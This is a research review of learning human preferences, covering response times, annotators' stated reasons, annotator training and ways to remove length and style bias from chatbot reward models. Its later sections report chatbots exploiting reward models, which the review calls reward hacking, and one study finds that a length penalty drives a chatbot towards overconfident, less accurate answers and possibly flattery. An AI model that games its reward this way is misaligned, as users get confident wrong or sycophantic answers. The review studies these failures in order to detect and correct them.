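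In BEAST, a researcher could treat the average payoff as what people want and the four tendencies as errors, though this would be a judgement, since someone who focuses on the worst outcome may simply dislike risk. A network trained on BEAST's choices no longer keeps the payoff and the tendencies separate. De Peuter's surrogate keeps what a person wants separate from how people choose by taking the person's preference weights as an input. Fine-tuning such a network on human data would blur the two again, because a surprising choice could be fitted by changing either the preference weights or the network's model of how people choose.

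### One network for many theories

In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) train a network, CogFormerV2, that takes a person's responses and response times and returns a probability distribution over the parameters of a theory. Earlier networks of this kind each worked for one version of one theory. CogFormerV2 covers three families of theories in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The researcher specifies which parameters to estimate and which experimental conditions affect them, and the possible combinations give about 14.6 billion versions.

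Training used 192 million simulated data sets and took about a day on one graphics processor. Researchers can then change a theory without retraining the network, which is worth a small loss of accuracy. On simulated test data, the typical error in the recovered parameters was larger than for networks dedicated to a single version: 0.054 against 0.046 in one family, 0.082 against 0.075 in another, and 0.049 against 0.043 in the third.

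The parameters have their intended meaning only if the theory describes the person. In three real experiments, CogFormerV2's fits broadly reproduced people's responses and response times, but in one the predicted times were off by an average of 110 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from the theories rather than the network.

They also tested the network on data simulated from a fourth family of theories. It recovered some of the parameters, but its uncertainty estimates did not match its actual errors. Fine-tuning on 12.8 million further simulations improved both, but the typical error was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for dedicated networks. A researcher who has already chosen one theory outside the original three families would therefore do better to train a network for that theory alone.

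## Collecting more than the choice: reasons, response times and trained annotators

CogFormerV2 learns from how long people take to choose as well as from what they choose. Extra measurements like this can replace some of a learner's assumptions. A student who says she picked Brown for its small classes gives the learner information that 20 more choices might not, provided she is right about her own reasons.

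### Asking which attributes mattered

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds questions to an ordinary comparison. In its main example, a forager chooses between two mushrooms that can differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. She also says which has the better colour, shape and so on, then describes in her own words what mattered.

The learner treats each answer about an attribute as a small choice of its own. With u_k(a) for the utility of option a's level on attribute k,

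P(a is better than b on attribute k) = σ(u_k(a) − u_k(b)).

It then minimises a weighted average of the errors on whole mushrooms and on single attributes, and equal weights worked best. The method requires utility to be a sum over attributes. Peng and colleagues concede that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any view on bounciness or colour.

People who explain a choice usually mention what mattered to them, so a forager who talks only about colour probably didn't care about weight. The learner can therefore create extra data by swapping the two mushrooms' weights, and nothing else, and assuming that she would make the same choice. If the mushrooms differ on all six attributes and she mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination turns one choice into 32.

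Suppose the student who chose Brown over Penn State mentions only class size. Her difference vector was (1, 1, 1), for class size, liberal arts and alphabetical order. Swapping the colleges' values on the last two attributes, separately and together, gives three more vectors with the same choice: (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). Liberal arts and alphabetical order now count against her choice as often as for it, so with equal penalties their best weights are zero. If the four pairs together count as one choice, class size gets a weight of 0.40. In the new pair, where alphabetical order favours the other college, the small-class college has a 60% chance of being chosen, up from 50% without her explanation. If each pair counts in full, as in the method of Peng and colleagues, the chance is 74%, but this treats one answer as four independent choices.

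The learner swaps only values that the two options have. If both colleges charge the same fees, the student has no reason to mention fees. Swapping the two values changes nothing, so the learner rightly draws no conclusion about whether she cares about fees.

With simulated foragers who answered every question correctly, the full method needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, especially when only one of the six attributes mattered. Dropping either the attribute questions or the swaps made the method slightly worse. A second test used flights with eight features and descriptions written by real people. The language model GPT-4 turned remarks such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops" into lists of relevant features. The full method again did better than learning from choices alone.

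Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. The full method again learned most accurately. People who answered attribute questions without describing their reasons took longer than those who only chose. People who also described their reasons showed no significant increase in time or frustration over those who only chose, which is odd because the paper describes their task as the same attribute questions plus a description. Groups of 12 are too small to show that the extra questions add no time or frustration.

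The researchers also gave participants scoring rules and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. They could easily say which attributes mattered because the rule was on the screen.

### Can people say why they chose?

Psychologists have long doubted that people know their own reasons. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. If such shoppers explain their choices to a learner, it will wrongly record whatever reason they give as a preference. Leaving out position does no harm, because they don't value it.

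Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report reliably on what they are attending to at the time, and make mistakes mainly when asked about something they never attended to. On that view, a researcher should question people immediately after they choose, and should ask what they compared rather than what caused their decision.

The statements by the Norwegian doctors who chose between medicines about which attributes they had ignored were often wrong, but including them in the model still improved its fit.

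Those doctors had explicitly said that they ignored an attribute. Not mentioning an attribute is weaker evidence, because someone who names her two main reasons may still care about a third. This is another reason to use a soft prior, which the learner could apply by giving each swapped pair a fraction of the weight of a real choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues' editable statements offer another safeguard, since the person can delete a wrong inference.

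Peng and colleagues acknowledge a practical problem with chatbot answers, which is that swapping the toxicity of two answers requires rewriting both. If the learner has a weight for each named attribute, a heavier penalty on the weights of unmentioned attributes would have a similar effect without any rewriting.

### What a fast choice reveals

Response times require no extra questions. The usual theory of them is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. A large difference in utility pushes the total towards the threshold quickly. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, write it as

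evidence after time t = (u(a) − u(b)) × t + random noise.

The person chooses a when the evidence reaches +½ and b when it reaches −½. With these thresholds, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the average response time is

average time = (P(a) − P(b)) / (2 × (u(a) − u(b))).

For two equally good options, the average is ¼. The table shows what the formulas imply as one option's lead grows.

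| Lead in utility | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

Choices help measure the strength of weak preferences, while response times help more with strong ones. Someone with a lead of 4 and someone with a lead of 8 will almost always make the same choice, but the second will take about half as long. A single response time provides little information, though, because the times vary widely. When the options are tied, the model's times have a standard deviation of 82% of their average.

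### Adapting to new people

Sun and colleagues use response times to help a network predict the choices of people unlike those in its training data. The network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models. Given a few of these people's choices, it predicts the next one without changing its weights.

They prove that a simplified, one-layer version of this network can't fully adapt to some people from choices alone, however many it reads. The network averages the difference vectors, each pointing towards the chosen option, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. Strong preferences barely raise the average, just as the chance of choosing the better option levels off in the table, and no single matrix can correct this for everyone. Rearranging the formula for average time gives

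u(a) − u(b) = (P(a) − P(b)) / (2 × average time).

This quantity is a weighted sum of the differences in features, so one matrix does work for everyone.

The paper describes this as restoring identifiability, which overstates the result. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary logistic regression recovers their weights from enough varied choices, without response times. The proof therefore shows a limit of the simplified network rather than of the choice data.

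The guarantee with response times also has demanding assumptions. Utility must be a weighted sum of known features, and many annotators with identical preferences must answer every pair so that the learner can average their choices and times. The formula counts time spent reading as time spent deciding. Suppose reading takes as long as the average decision between two equally preferred options. The formula then estimates a true lead of 1 as 0.48 and a lead of 8 as 1.6, so a preference eight times as strong appears only about three times as strong.

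In simulations with new types of people, response times raised the accuracy of the one-layer network from 78.3% to 89.1% and that of GPT-2, a larger language model, from 69.4% to 87.5%. For people like those in the training data, response times lowered the one-layer network's accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8% and GPT-2's from 92.5% to 90.5%.

The real data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one item from the chosen pair at random. Sun and colleagues kept some participants out of training and treated them as a new type. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy on these held-out participants.

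| Choices read first | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

A gain of seven points after 16 choices is substantial, but the options' features were the participants' own ratings of how much they liked each food. The network had to learn only how people combine two ratings when they don't know which food they will get.

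### Ranking choices by speed

Response times also depend on a person's reading speed, the length and difficulty of the options, and any other tasks on the screen. A decision heuristic can make response times unrelated to preference strength. For example, someone who considers only one attribute may answer just as fast when the options are nearly equal overall as when one is much better.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore use only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those answered by one annotator. Each comparison has a lead s, the utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary one with a lead of zero at the bottom. For two comparisons, the probability of the observed ranking is

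[e^s_fast / (e^s_fast + e^s_slow + 1)] × [e^s_slow / (e^s_slow + 1)].

If the chosen option leads by 2 in the fast choice and by 1 in the slow one, the formula gives a probability of 49%, compared with 22% if the leads are swapped. The Bradley-Terry model ignores speed, so it gives both cases the same probability. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so a researcher can mix timed and untimed choices.

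In simulations where some groups of choices were much slower than others, ResponseRank performed as well as the Bradley-Terry model while using only 61% to 83% as much data. It did worse when the researchers shuffled the response times, which confirms that the times were informative.

Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot answers, with four judgements on each pair. Ranking the comparisons by response time worked poorly even when the researchers grouped them by annotator and text length. They suspect that the annotation form was the cause, because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several categories and justify their answers.

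Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed worked better. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

Measuring agreement by collecting four judgements on one pair uses money that could have bought one judgement on each of three more pairs, and the experiment doesn't compare these two ways of spending it. Four people may also agree on which option is better even if none of them cares much about the difference.

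### Changing the annotator instead of the model

The researcher can also keep a simple model and get people to choose in the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a van drives across a grid. Each move subtracts at least a point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants learned these scores and then compared short clips of the van's route.

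The learner has to assume how people judge a clip. The *partial return* model adds up the points scored during the clip. The *regret* model measures how far the route falls short of the best possible play. Suppose two clips start from the same place and last three moves. In one, the van collects two coins but ends eight moves from the destination. In the other, it collects none but ends four moves away. The first clip has the higher partial return, −1 compared with −3. The second has the lower regret, because the best final score still possible is 43 points, compared with 41 after the first.

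One intervention displayed the relevant score beside each clip. This only tests whether people will use such information, since a real learner wouldn't have the scores in advance. Another taught participants to calculate the score and gave them 18 practice pairs, with feedback on 12. An easier one changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret. The table shows the share of choices that matched the intended model, without and with each intervention.

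| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displays and training had large effects, but training in regret did not carry over to a different game. Participants trained in regret found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that two games and a difficult calculation had tired them out. Changing the question helped only when the aim was to encourage partial return. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage a third model significantly moved people towards regret instead.

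The small groups make these results less certain. The significance tests treat hundreds of choices as independent, although they come from about ten people per group. In the training experiment, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining people in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

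Closer agreement with a model usually made the learned scores more useful. But after training in partial return, people followed that model far more often, yet the learner did worse than with untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the model. If both clips have three moves, adding five points to every move adds 15 to each clip, so choices between them can't reveal the change. The change can still ruin the van's behaviour, because if every move gains points, the van can score more by continuing to drive than by arriving.

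### Does training steer people?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Every question has some influence on how people answer it, and even the neutral wording produced choices that fitted regret much better than partial return. If the learner will interpret choices by a particular rule, telling people the rule is arguably more honest than leaving them to guess.

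The participants' opinions are less reassuring. People trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for regret. In the different game, the ratings were 4.8 and 6.6, yet people followed partial return 86% of the time, so many were evidently applying a rule they only partly accepted.

In this game, the researchers had set the scores, so they could check whether the learner recovered them. Real preferences have no known scores to check against, and a trained annotator's consistent choices may just reflect the training. This risk is smaller when annotators are taught what to compare, such as a whole route instead of one clip, than when they are taught which attributes matter. It also helps to ask annotators whether they agree with the rule, and to compare their choices with those of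 an untrained group.

Untrained people made 56% to 73% of their choices consistently with the regret model. A researcher could therefore skip the training and fit that model to people's choices, although this takes more computing because the learner must repeatedly work out the best possible play.

### Choosing what to collect

Response times are easy to record, so any project can log them, along with the annotator and the length of the options. Response times are most likely to help when people choose quickly between things they can see at a glance, such as snacks or photographs. They are unlikely to help with long chatbot answers. A researcher can check by shuffling the times within each annotator's choices and fitting the model again. If held-out accuracy doesn't fall, the times aren't improving the model's predictions.

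Asking for reasons makes the most sense when each person will make only a few choices and the options have attributes that people can name. If an explanation takes as long as a choice, asking for one every time halves the number of choices a person can make in the same time. It takes less time to ask only about pairs whose attributes have always gone together so far, as class size and alphabetical order did for the student.

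For a reward model shared by many users, using agreement between annotators is better supported by evidence than using response times. The case for agreement is stronger still if the project already collects several judgements per pair, but agreement can't help a model learn one person's tastes.

Training annotators is best suited to long tasks in which people judge only a part at a time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most chatbots are trained on comparisons of single answers, where partial return and regret hardly differ. Training their annotators roughly doubled the session, so they paid $7.50 instead of $3.75 for 50 choices, or an extra 7.5 cents per choice. For an annotator who stays for 500 choices, the same training would add less than a cent per choice. Asking annotators a different question adds nothing to the cost of a choice, but it needs a pilot, since it may shift their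 choices towards a model that nobody intended.

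## Keeping incidental features out of language-model rewards

Two chatbot answers to the same question can differ in accuracy, length, layout and tone, and we can't tell from the annotator's choice which difference decided it. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra final layer that turns its representation of a question and an answer into a score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model. If the chosen answers are mostly longer, a model that rewards length will fit the data well, just as a model that rewarded alphabetical order fitted the student's choice of Brown. The mistake matters more here, because developers then train a chatbot to produce whatever scores highest.

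### How much style affects the score

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer correctly explains that plants stop producing chlorophyll. The other is longer, uses bold type and includes a made-up "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a reward model with seven billion parameters, gave the false answer a slightly higher score.

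RM-Bench, a standard set of test pairs, measures this more systematically. Each pair has a better answer and a worse one, and the benchmark varies which of them is longer and more heavily formatted. The table shows how often three reward models scored the better answer higher in tests by Shinoda and colleagues. The largest, INF, led the RewardBench ranking of reward models in December 2025.

| Reward model | Better answer is more polished | Same style | Worse answer is more polished |
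|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 87% | 71% | 46% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion | 88% | 76% | 50% |
| INF, 70 billion | 93% | 80% | 52% |

When style favours the worse answer, even the largest model does little better than a coin toss. A rough way to compare style with content is to assume that the log-odds of a correct verdict are the content lead plus the style lead when the better answer is more polished, and the content lead minus the style lead when the worse answer is. For INF, the largest model, this gives a content lead of 1.32 and a style lead of 1.23. The calculation also predicts 79% accuracy when the styles match, close to the measured 80%. For FsfairX both leads are about 1.0, and for GRM they are 0.85 and 1.02. In these tests, style affects the verdict about as much as content does. The largest model is more accurate because it judges content better, and style affects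 it at least as much as the others.

Tone also affects rewards, though there is less evidence about how much. On RewardBench, FsfairX was right 91% of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71% of the time when it had fewer. Those pairs also differ in other ways, so exclamation marks may not explain the whole gap. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even leading reward models show sycophancy (favouring answers that agree with the user) and overconfidence. They are also sensitive to the writing style of particular language models. A chatbot built on the same base model as its reward model may therefore get inflated scores for familiar phrasing.

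### Why a longer answer wins

Suppose every extra 100 words in a chatbot's answer usually adds one relevant fact. Three readers can then make exactly the same choices for different reasons. One enjoys detail and picks the longer answer for its own sake. Another only wants facts and picks the longer answer because it has more of them. The third also only wants facts but has no time to check them, so they guess from the length.

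For the reader who enjoys detail, length is an attribute with a positive weight, while for the reader who wants facts it is an incidental difference. For the hurried reader, it is a decision heuristic that influences her choice even though she doesn't value length. Padding one answer with 100 empty words would distinguish the other two from the fact-seeker, who gains nothing from the extra words. Giving the hurried reader time to check the answers would then distinguish her from the reader who enjoys detail.

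Research on reward models mostly uses a statistical definition instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the average true reward does not depend on it once the question and the other features are known. By this definition, length is spurious for both the fact-seeker and the hurried reader if the facts are among the other features. If nobody measures the facts, length predicts the true reward and counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues accept that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features are spurious.

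The choice of test set can also make an accurate reward model look biased. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds its test set from people's votes between two chatbot answers. It keeps only pairs in which the person voted for the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that overrates length will do badly on these pairs, but so will one that has correctly learned that most people like longer answers, because the test set leaves out every vote for the longer answer.

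Including length as an input to a reward model can even improve its predictions. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four features: length, toxicity, whether the answer refuses the request, and how similar it is to the question. On a public data set of choices between chatbot answers, the models all scored below 0.74 without these features, and the best scored 0.84 with them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain shows that the features help predict choices, as they would for all three readers.

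### Finding out what a data set rewards

Developers have to find an incidental feature before they can remove it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another. To check whether a trained model uses each remaining pattern, the method has a language model edit the pattern out of a text while preserving its meaning, then tests whether the trained model's prediction changes.

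The last step matters because a model may not use every pattern in its training data. In a data set about whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, but a model trained on the data may not rely on it. Of ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, one model used nine and another used six. They also searched RewardBench 2 and found readable spurious patterns, but they applied only the statistical steps there, so the result doesn't show which patterns reward models use.

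Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also extract readable descriptions from preference data. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) follows them in measuring how well a description fits. It splits a reward model into 20 smaller scorers, called experts, and trains the model to send each comparison to only a few of them. People can then read the comparisons each expert handles and describe what they have in common. One expert specialises in requests for advice about personal, professional or academic challenges. Such a description shows when an expert is used, but a developer would still have to find out what the expert rewards in an answer.

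A readable audit can show that a data set rewards lists or apologies. Finding out whether the raters wanted lists, or whether lists merely came with better answers, requires either testing an edited answer or getting a judgement from someone who knows the raters.

### Attributes whose weights depend on the community

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) builds on multi-attribute decision making, the psychological idea that people judge an option on several attributes and weigh them according to the context. It uses 19 attributes. Nine concern style, such as formality, verbosity, humour and empathy. The other ten are the basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and achievement.

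The method first trains a small model to recognise each attribute. A large language model rewrites a comment at several levels of, say, formality, while trying to keep its meaning and other attributes fixed. For each pair of rewrites, the small model learns a score r by minimising

−log σ(r(more formal version) − r(less formal version)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the rewriting instructions in place of a person's choice. A second model then predicts preferences from

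h(text) + the sum over attributes k of α_k × h_k,

where h(text) is its own representation of the question and answer, and h_k is the representation from the small model for attribute k. The weights α_k are positive, add up to one, and depend on the text and the community.

Li and colleagues tested this on Reddit, treating the comment with more net votes as the preferred one. The table gives average accuracy across 45 communities.

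| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 57.9% |
| Reward model trained on the text | 80.9% |
| The same, with information about timing | 83.7% |
| With attribute scores added to the text | 84.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 46.6% is relative to GPT-4o, which was not trained on these votes. Against the best earlier method, the 19 attributes add 1.2 percentage points. Timing information adds 2.8 points, although presumably few people value a comment for its timing. On comments from a month after the training period, accuracy fell to 69.3% for PrefPalette and 68.0% for the version with timing but no attributes.

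The weights vary in plausible ways. Verbosity has its largest influence in r/AskHistorians, where readers expect thorough answers, and its smallest in r/NoStupidQuestions. A length penalty that suits one community would therefore remove something the other values. But a weight measures the size of a feature's influence, not its direction, so a large weight on sarcasm could mean that a community enjoys it or dislikes it. As a check, Li and colleagues correlated verbosity with votes and found correlations of 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. These agree with the model's ranking but explain under 2% of the variation in either community.

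The method also switches off the attribute models more and more often during training, so that the finished model can work without them. The weights therefore show what helped during training, but not necessarily how the finished model predicts.

### Training pairs that isolate a relevant quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the training data instead of the model. They assume that true quality depends only on the question and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. They treat all other attributes, including length and layout, as spurious and don't need to list them. Their method, Crome, has four steps.

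1. A language model names the causal attributes for a question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The reward model should score the better version higher.
3. The method takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither is now relevant, so the reward model should give each a 50% chance of winning.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

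The third step addresses a side effect of the second. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could learn to reward length. When the answers are paired with an unrelated question, the longer one gets no credit, so the reward model has to learn a different feature that explains why it won before. Peng and colleagues similarly swapped attributes that people had not mentioned in their explanations, whereas Crome uses a language model to determine which attributes should matter.

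Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% on average, 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. It also did better than other methods on a test that rewords answers. These results support the training method, but they don't show that raters share the language model's list. The assumption that two irrelevant answers tie is also open to doubt. Someone who gets two such answers may well prefer the shorter one, or the one that isn't rude, but the reward model learns from these pairs that such differences don't matter.

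### Letting a few factors explain each answer

The Bayesian non-negative reward model of Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, needs no list of good or bad attributes. It scores an answer a as

r(a) = the sum over factors k of θ_k(a) × Φ_k.

Here θ_k(a) is how strongly the answer shows factor k, and Φ_k is how much that factor is worth in every answer. Both are zero or positive. Each has a Gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers that can put most of its probability near zero. The learner then maximises

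the expected log-probability of the choices − η × (the distance of θ and Φ from their priors),

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and η sets the strength of the prior. The language model supplies a distribution for each θ_k instead of a single number, so the reward can express uncertainty.

Suppose the factors are accuracy and bullet points. Answer A has levels of 2 for accuracy and 0 for bullet points, and answer B has levels of 1 and 4. If accuracy is worth 1 and bullet points 0.3, B wins by 2.2 to 2. If the prior pulls the value of bullet points to zero, A wins by 2 to 1. Duan and colleagues found this kind of correction in 25.5% of test pairs, where the levels alone would have favoured the wrong answer but the factor values reversed the result.

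The model helps most when data are scarce or the starting model is weak. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, it matched the RewardBench score of an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. When the researchers started from a strong reward model that scored 93.1%, the score rose only to 93.6%.

The effect on style bias is less clear. On the RM-Bench pairs where the worse answer is more polished, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123, but accuracy rose only from about 34% to about 36% (inferred from the paper's reported averages). Where style favoured the better answer, accuracy rose from 76% to 83%, so the gap between the two kinds of pair widened slightly.

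As with the student's choice of college, a sparse prior does not identify which factors should be kept. If one factor represents length and helps explain thousands of choices, the data will easily outweigh the prior's pull towards zero.

### Removing everything that goes with a known bias

Another approach starts from a bias that the developer can measure. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden variables generate each text, and that some of them are statistically independent of the measured bias S. The aim is to recover the independent ones, Z_C, and train the reward model on nothing else. A network compresses the text into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the text from them, while minimising

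reconstruction error + β × (distance from the prior) + λ × (dependence between Z_C and S).

Ng and colleagues prove that this can recover the information in Z_C if the other hidden variables respond to S in enough ways. In simulations where the hidden variables were known, the recovered variables and the true ones explained 83% of each other's variance on average.

They then added a bias to a set of questions and answers. In training, the phrase "Yes, you are right" appeared mostly in the correct answer, but how often it did differed between test sets. The lowest accuracy across the test sets was 63% for their method, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random guessing. In a second experiment, product reviews that mentioned colour were positive and those that mentioned size were negative. Their method's lowest accuracy there was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model.

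The method works on a phrase that someone inserted, but length is harder. If longer answers contain more facts, the number of facts depends on length, so the method would class that number as spurious and hide it from the reward model. Statistical independence is a sensible definition of "bias-free" for a planted phrase, but with length it would discard what the fact-seeking reader wanted.

Ng and colleagues also prove that differences between raters can be used to separate legitimate factors from biases that nobody has measured. If every rater uses all the legitimate factors, and no illegitimate factor is shared by all raters, then the factors they all share are the legitimate ones. They note that an illegitimate factor used by everyone would be indistinguishable from a legitimate one. A taste that only some people have would also be classed as illegitimate.

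### Holding neurons at their usual value

Retraining a reward model takes time, so Shinoda and colleagues try to correct an existing one as it runs. They measure five features of each answer: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the question. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activity rises or falls with it most consistently over 500 test pairs. When the model scores a new answer, they set each of those neurons to its median activity. Two answers that differ only in length should then produce similar activity in the rest of the network.

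The table compares this with two corrections for length alone, using FsfairX on RM-Bench. One subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character. The other, local regression, estimates the usual reward at each length and subtracts it. The last column repeats the earlier rough calculation of the style lead.

| Correction | Better answer is more polished | Worse answer is more polished | Style lead |
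|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% | 1.02 |
| Fixed length penalty | 82% | 60% | 0.58 |
| Local regression on length | 60% | 80% | −0.50 |
| Neurons held at their median | 89% | 49% | 1.06 |

Local regression overcorrects and leaves the model biased against polished answers. Its overall accuracy is 71.3%, the same as with no correction, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the reversal. Holding the neurons at their median doesn't change FsfairX's style bias, but it raises GRM's accuracy on the harder pairs from 46% to 48%.

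Shinoda and colleagues regard the lack of a trade-off as the method's advantage, and the method did help in training chatbots. They used GRM to label pairs of answers and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the labels. Its win rate on a benchmark that adjusts for length rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, slightly above the 40.6% it reached with labels from the 70-billion-parameter model. Its answers stayed the same length on average, so a weaker bias toward length is unlikely to explain the gain. The method chooses neurons by correlation, so they may also carry other information.

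### When one bias takes the place of another

Removing a feature from the reward does not stop the chatbot from exploiting the features that remain. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, against a reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They trained it four times at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8).

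| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended without changing accuracy on a multiple-choice test. But the chatbot became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

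A small calculation shows how this can happen. The standard training objective rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original chatbot. Its solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 in the original answers, with a correlation of −0.5 because hedging takes words. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two and they follow a joint bell curve, training moves the averages by

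change in length = (weight on length − 0.5 × weight on confidence) / β

change in confidence = (weight on confidence − 0.5 × weight on length) / β.

With both weights at 0.5 and β at 1, length and confidence each rise by 0.25. If a developer removes only the weight on length, length instead falls by 0.25 and confidence rises by 0.5, twice as much as before. Someone auditing the reward model's weights would judge the change a success, because the weight on length is gone and the weight on confidence is unchanged.

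Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test answers, but with different original chatbots. After training, the first chatbot improves without acquiring a new bias, and the second improves but acquires one. The third gets worse because of a new bias, and the fourth gets worse without one. No score computed on the fixed test answers can distinguish these cases, even if it uses the true reward. Researchers can distinguish them by measuring the trained chatbot's quality and its other features.

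Their experiment is stronger evidence of the danger than of the mechanism behind it. It used one small chatbot and one reward model, and a 0.04 rise in confidence hardly explains a 15-point fall in accuracy. Accuracy may instead have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact, in which case the penalty removed something useful.

Other results add evidence of this danger. Lamparth and colleagues also tested local regression on length with five reward models. Across all questions, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the correlation became negative for the four strongest models on one benchmark, and for three of them it was stronger than before. They also examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took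 the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour flattery. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. Many measured only the bias they had targeted. Anyone who fixes biases one at a time therefore needs to test each fix on a chatbot trained with the new reward, or at least on the highest-scoring of many sampled answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and repeating the test with at least two different starting chatbots. Correcting several biases together helps only with the biases chosen for correction, so the chatbot may still exploit a feature that nobody measured.

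### What the methods assume about raters

Sparse factors, causal attributes and variables independent of length are all assumptions about the data, not about how raters think. A sparse model could predict a rater's choices well whether the rater considers two qualities or 20. Duan and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that sparsity helps a reward model generalise, but not that raters attend to few things. Crome's causal graph likewise assumes that quality depends on the attributes a language model lists, but it does not describe how a person reads an answer or judges it.

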